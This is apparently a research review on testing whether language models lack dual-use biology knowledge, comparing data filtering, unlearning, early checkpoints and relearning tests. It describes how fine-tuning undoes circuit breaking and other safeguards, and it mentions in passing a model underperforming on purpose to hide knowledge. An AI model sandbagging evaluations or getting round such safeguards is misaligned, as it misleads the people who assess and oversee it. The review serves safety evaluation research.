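The final model and a filtered model differ mainly in whether they were trained on the removed text, so a gap between them shows what that text contributed. A gap between the final model and an early checkpoint also includes everything else the model learned in between. An unlearned model keeps most of that other learning, but it once had the knowledge, so researchers have to show that the knowledge is gone.

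A filtered model may still have seen some of the subject. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) gives the example of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that learned some French from short quotations in its English training documents. A filter that classifies whole documents could miss similar fragments of biology.

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes another way to get a reference. Training confines the unwanted knowledge to a small part of the weights, which the developer can then remove, so a single training run produces one model with the capability and one without it.

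### The Deep Ignorance filters

The most detailed evidence comes from the 6.9-billion-parameter models that O'Brien and colleagues trained, some with and some without text on dual-use biology. They filtered out this text in up to two stages.

1. The blocklist flags documents by their technical terms, which Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, extracted from research papers on dual-use biology.
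2. A smaller language model, ModernBERT, reads the flagged documents and clears those it judges harmless. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned it for this on about 198,000 labelled documents.

The strong filter, which uses only the blocklist, removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of the annealing documents. The weak filter adds the second stage and removed 4.96% of the annealing documents. An "extra weak" filter, with a more lenient second stage, removed 0.94% of the pretraining documents and 2.02% of the annealing documents. Even with both stages used throughout, filtering added less than 1% to the training computation.

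The blocklist caught 98% of the labelled test documents on dual-use biology, but only 44% to 58% of the documents it flagged were on that topic. The list includes terms such as "bioinformatics" and "inactivated vaccine", so the strong filter also removed a lot of ordinary biology. The filtered models trained on some of the remaining text more than once to reach the same total of 550 billion tokens.

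### What filtering did to the scores

The table shows scores on the two harder versions of WMDP-Bio and the average score on four tests of general knowledge and language. EleutherAI publishes these figures with the models.

| Model | Multiple choice | Cloze | General average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Unfiltered, before annealing | 38.3% | 36.1% | 60.2% |
| Extra weak filter | 38.0% | 29.4% | 55.8% |
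| Weak filter | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Strong filter, before annealing | 33.3% | 25.7% | 60.0% |
| Unfiltered, with circuit breaking and adversarial training | 27.4% | 24.4% | 56.4% |

The strong filter lowered the cloze score to chance and general ability by about half a point. Each row reports a single model, so differences of a point or less mean little.

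Going back to the checkpoint before annealing lowered the multiple-choice score by 4.7 points and the cloze score by only 0.3, compared with 7.6 and 11.9 points for the strong filter. That checkpoint scores about the same on multiple choice as the model with the extra weak filter, but almost seven points higher on the cloze questions. A developer who tested it only with multiple choice would underestimate how much it had learned.

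The strongly filtered model scored 35.4% on the multiple-choice questions, about seven standard errors above chance, so 25% is the wrong score to expect from a model trained without the flagged documents. It may have worked out some answers from general biology or from cues in the questions, or learned them from text the filter missed. EleutherAI's rule of taking the latest checkpoint that scores near random would therefore pick one that does worse than the filtered model. Such a checkpoint probably also lacks ordinary biology knowledge or the ability to handle the question format. Where a filtered model exists, its score would be a more sensible threshold.

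### Resistance to further training

The model with the lowest multiple-choice score in the table was trained on all the biology data. O'Brien and colleagues applied circuit breaking to it. They also disturbed its activations to bring out unwanted answers and trained it against them. Judged by its score, it has less knowledge of biology than any of the filtered models.

Further training reversed that order. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of dual-use biology, more than ten times what existing post-training safeguards could withstand. Even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking, but it didn't change the filtered models' biology scores.

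305 million tokens is not much, only about 1/1,800 of the original training. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands more. They think good data would be harder to get than compute, since the WMDP datasets and questions cost over $200,000 to make. It is not known how much fine-tuning it would take with truly hazardous data.

O'Brien and colleagues also added false biology documents to the annealing mix, expecting them to suppress the true facts. This did not convincingly improve on filtering alone, and fine-tuning on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores. False documents should not teach correct answers, so the researchers suspect that the documents made the models familiar enough with biology to exploit cues in the questions. A score that rises during a relearning test may therefore partly reflect better guessing.

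The results may not extend from knowledge to behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another group had trained on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text. These models were not consistently harder to fine-tune than models trained on unfiltered data. Their explanation is that scientific facts are precise and come from a small share of documents, while being rude or complying with harmful requests needs no precise knowledge. If so, a model that never saw examples of a behaviour may be a poor reference for a model that lacks it.

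### Information supplied in the prompt

Filtering does not stop a model from using facts that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to help write 1,000 biology questions from research paper abstracts, then asked models the questions with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well with the abstract. Circuit breaking made models worse at using the abstract, so the two safeguards complement each other, but no model resisted fine-tuning combined with the abstract.

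This is a serious weakness for an open model connected to a search tool, although a person with that tool could also look up the facts directly. It could be an advantage for a company that keeps its weights private, because the company could give only trusted users access to a database of dual-use facts.

The same pair of tests could help judge an early checkpoint. A model that lacks only the facts should fail without the abstract and succeed with it. If a checkpoint fails both ways, it may be unable to read the abstract or follow the question, so its failure without the abstract is weak evidence that it lacks the facts.

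### Why slow relearning is better evidence than a low score

A low score can mean that a model lacks the knowledge or that the knowledge is suppressed, and the speed of relearning can help tell which. Suppressed knowledge may return after only a small change to the weights, whereas a model without the knowledge has to learn it from the training text. The held-out-fact test uses the same idea, but its fine-tuning doesn't teach the answers. According to *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, the test should also be fairly robust to a model that underperforms on purpose.

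Siddiqui and colleagues demonstrated this most clearly with image classifiers, which are small enough to retrain for comparison. They trained the models further on only the retained photographs. Accuracy on the forgotten photographs rose from about 50% to nearly 100% in several unlearned models, but stayed at about 50% in a model retrained without those photographs. The models had matched on accuracy before this further training, so the difference shows that the unlearned ones still held information about the forgotten photographs.

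The classifiers had to forget 500 unusual photographs of aeroplanes. Typical photographs would not have worked, because a retrained model classifies them correctly without having seen them, so classifying them correctly is not evidence that a model remembers them. WMDP has a similar problem, since the filtered models still score 35% on it. Researchers who use it to look for leftover knowledge should focus on questions that a filtered model gets wrong.

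Siddiqui and colleagues also averaged the original and retrained models' weights in varying proportions and found that accuracy collapsed partway between the two. For many of the unlearned models, averaging with the original caused no such collapse, which suggests that unlearning had barely changed their weights. The methods that changed the weights most, and so best resisted relearning, also lowered accuracy on new photographs.

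The recovery was somewhat weaker when the further training used new photographs instead of retained ones. The results of this test would be harder to interpret for an early checkpoint than for a finished classifier, which has little general ability left to gain. More training on ordinary text would improve the checkpoint's general ability as well as bring back anything it had forgotten.

### Copying outputs into fresh weights

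Lee and colleagues trained a bilingual model to imitate an English-only one. The two models' outputs matched, so no benchmark score could have revealed a difference between them, but the bilingual model relearned Korean much faster than the English-only model learned it.

Lee and colleagues built a method on the finding that a copy trained from random weights relearned unwanted abilities slowly. They applied one of three unlearning methods to a model, then trained a second model from random weights to imitate the result. The second model learned the wanted abilities, but relearned the unwanted ones much more slowly than the unlearned model did. In some cases, it relearned them almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data.

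The copy can only be as good as the model it imitates. In the arithmetic experiments, the aim was to remove multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. RMU left the model with 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction and 6.8% on multiplication and division, while a method that makes the model maximally uncertain left 80% and 1.3%. Copying the RMU model gave less protection than copying the other model, but more than unlearning alone.

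The method needs labels for less than 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas filtering requires a judgement about every document. However, training a copy from random weights takes a lot of computation, so Lee and colleagues also developed a version that starts from damaged weights and needs less. Starting from an early checkpoint might also save computation, since it already has basic language ability, but this would help only if the checkpoint had not learned the subject.

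### Filtering single tokens

Rathi and Radford tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping related biology. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and compared removing whole documents with removing individual tokens. For the second approach, they used a classifier to label each token as medical or not. They then either kept the medical tokens as context without training the model to predict them, or replaced them with a placeholder.

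Removing tokens reduced biology ability less for the same loss of medical ability. The 1.8-billion-parameter models scored near chance on two medical exams. When asked common health questions, those trained with token filtering answered correctly at most a tenth as often as the unfiltered model.

Rathi and Radford also measured how far filtering set the models back by estimating how much computation it would take to train an unfiltered model that predicts medical text equally badly. For their largest model, filtering documents was equivalent to using about 30 times less computation, and replacing tokens to using over 7,000 times less. The computation used to train their models varies by only about a factor of 100, so the second figure must come from extending the trend below the smallest model.

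These ratios give a rough idea of how early a checkpoint would have to be. In a run of 119,209 steps, like O'Brien and colleagues', a thirtieth of the computation is about step 4,000, and a 7,000th is about step 17. The true steps would be somewhat later, because an early checkpoint of a large model predicts text less well than a small model fully trained with the same computation. Even so, a checkpoint with as little medical knowledge as the token-filtered model would have learned hardly any English.

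In the relearning test, Rathi and Radford measured how much medical text each model needed to match the unfiltered model. At the largest size, the model trained with document filtering needed 1.5 times as many tokens as the RMU model. The model trained with medical tokens hidden from the loss needed three times as many, and the one trained with those tokens replaced needed 13 times as many. As in the earlier case, the model that did worst at first recovered fastest: RMU started with a much higher loss on medical text than any of the filtered models, but that loss fell almost immediately.

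The filtered models still knew something about medicine. A simple classifier trained on their activations could tell medical from non-medical tokens almost as well as one trained on the unfiltered model's, but it did much worse at telling neurology from infectious disease. A model can apparently recognise a subject it knows little about, so activations that distinguish that subject from others aren't enough reason to reject a model as a reference.

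### When relearning speed misleads

Relearning speed depends on more than what a model knows. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* tested this on O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered and strongly filtered models. The researchers rewrote some of the weights in a form that leaves every output unchanged, then fine-tuned each model for 293 steps.

| | Questions used in fine-tuning | Other questions |
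|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rewritten | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, rewritten | 61.5% | 42.7% |

They conclude that the filtered models' resistance is an artefact of how the weights happen to be written. The evidence for that is mixed. The rewritten filtered model caught up on the questions it trained on, which it could have done by memorizing the answers, but it was still six points behind on the other questions. With three runs per model, that gap could be due to chance. The test also ran for far fewer steps than O'Brien and colleagues' 10,000.

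The result for the rewritten unfiltered model is harder to dismiss, because that model had trained on all the biology yet ended up no better than the filtered model on the other questions. So slow relearning alone can't prove that the knowledge is absent. Nobody would have deliberately rewritten an early checkpoint, but the scale of a model's weights changes during training, and that might also affect how fast it relearns.

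The order of training can have a similar effect. The same paper describes a model whose single weight is also its prediction. The weight starts at 0, and one training example has an answer of either 1 or −1. In this version, which uses illustrative numbers, each training step moves the weight halfway to the answer. All the other examples have an answer of 0, so each later step halves the weight. Each fine-tuning step then moves the weight a tenth of the remaining distance to the answer, until the prediction is within about 0.14 of it.

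| Training steps after the example | Weight, if the answer is 1 | Steps to relearn |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 12 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 16 |
| 3 | 0.0625 | 18 |
| 10 | 0.0005 | 19 |
| The model never saw the example | 0 | 19 |

After ten more training steps, the weight is tiny but still positive, and its sign reveals that the answer was 1. The model therefore still contains the answer, yet it relearns it no faster than a model that never saw it. In experiments with a 160-million-parameter Pythia model, relearning also tended to be faster when the target data had come later in training. A checkpoint trained on a hazardous document long ago could thus pass a relearning test while still retaining information from that document.

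Glarou and Jaggi found that actively suppressing medical knowledge during pretraining can even make a model slower to relearn it than filtering alone. Researchers therefore can't use relearning speed alone to rank models by how little they know. They also need to know how fast a comparable model without the knowledge would learn it, which they can measure only with a filtered model.

### The missing comparison

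No one appears to have compared an early unfiltered checkpoint with a filtered model of similar general ability on the same relearning test. EleutherAI has released the models needed for this comparison, but the documentation for its unlearning code reports no relearning result for an early checkpoint.

Matching for ability matters because a weak model may relearn slowly regardless of what it already knows. For example, a model's loss on virology papers could be due partly to weak general language skills and partly to missing knowledge of virology.

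| | Language part | Virology part | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final unfiltered model | 2.0 | 0.2 | 2.2 |
| Filtered model | 2.0 | 0.6 | 2.6 |
| Early unfiltered checkpoint | 2.5 | 0.3 | 2.8 |

The filtered model has to lower its loss by 0.4 to reach the final model's 2.2, and the checkpoint has to lower its loss by 0.6. The checkpoint would probably take longer and so appear to have learned less virology than the filtered model, although it has already learned most of it.

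*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* shows how misleading this can be in an experiment with BERT-Tiny, a very small language model. Three versions of the model started with almost the same accuracy on a task.

| | Accuracy before fine-tuning | Steps to reach the target accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, but never trained on the task | About 50% | 75 |
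| Trained on the task, then unlearned | 53% | 252 |
| Random weights | 50% | More than 1,000 |

A model with random weights is in effect the earliest possible checkpoint, and it was by far the slowest to learn because it had no training at all, not just none on this task. The unlearned model was also slower than the one that had never trained on the task, so relearning speed would have ranked those two in the wrong order.

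*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* found that damage to a finished model can have the same effect. Models that unlearning had barely changed also regained little, because they had lost little. A small recovery is informative only if the model started with a low score and its other abilities were intact.

It is unclear how much this affects a checkpoint from the middle of training. Chang and colleagues' larger model gained about as much from each exposure to a fact after 170 billion tokens of training as it did much later. If that also holds for fine-tuning, weakness would be a serious problem mainly for much earlier checkpoints, which are the ones most likely not to have learned the data.

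*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) provides some precedent for matching. It saves models at every stage of unlearning, runs the relearning test on each, and compares only those with nearly the same starting accuracy and similar loss on ordinary text. Without this matching, one method can seem to recover less only because it started from a higher score. An unfiltered control is also needed. The paper on protein models notes that fine-tuning Evo 2, a DNA model, on the viral genomes its developers had excluded improves some of its dual-use capabilities, but nobody knows how well it would have done without the filtering.

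With EleutherAI's models, researchers could pair pretraining checkpoints from the unfiltered and strongly filtered runs by step. The two models in each pair would have trained on the same number of tokens and should have similar general ability. At 500 billion tokens, they averaged 60.2% and 60.0% on the four general tests. Researchers would then give both models the same relearning test on dual-use biology, and repeat it on an unrelated subject to check that the two learn equally fast in general.

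If the unfiltered checkpoint relearned biology faster than its filtered counterpart, it had probably already acquired some of the knowledge, whatever its WMDP score. The latest pair to relearn at the same speed would show the last checkpoint that researchers could reasonably treat as lacking the knowledge. That checkpoint may come very early in training, since the unfiltered run included about 290 flagged documents in every step.
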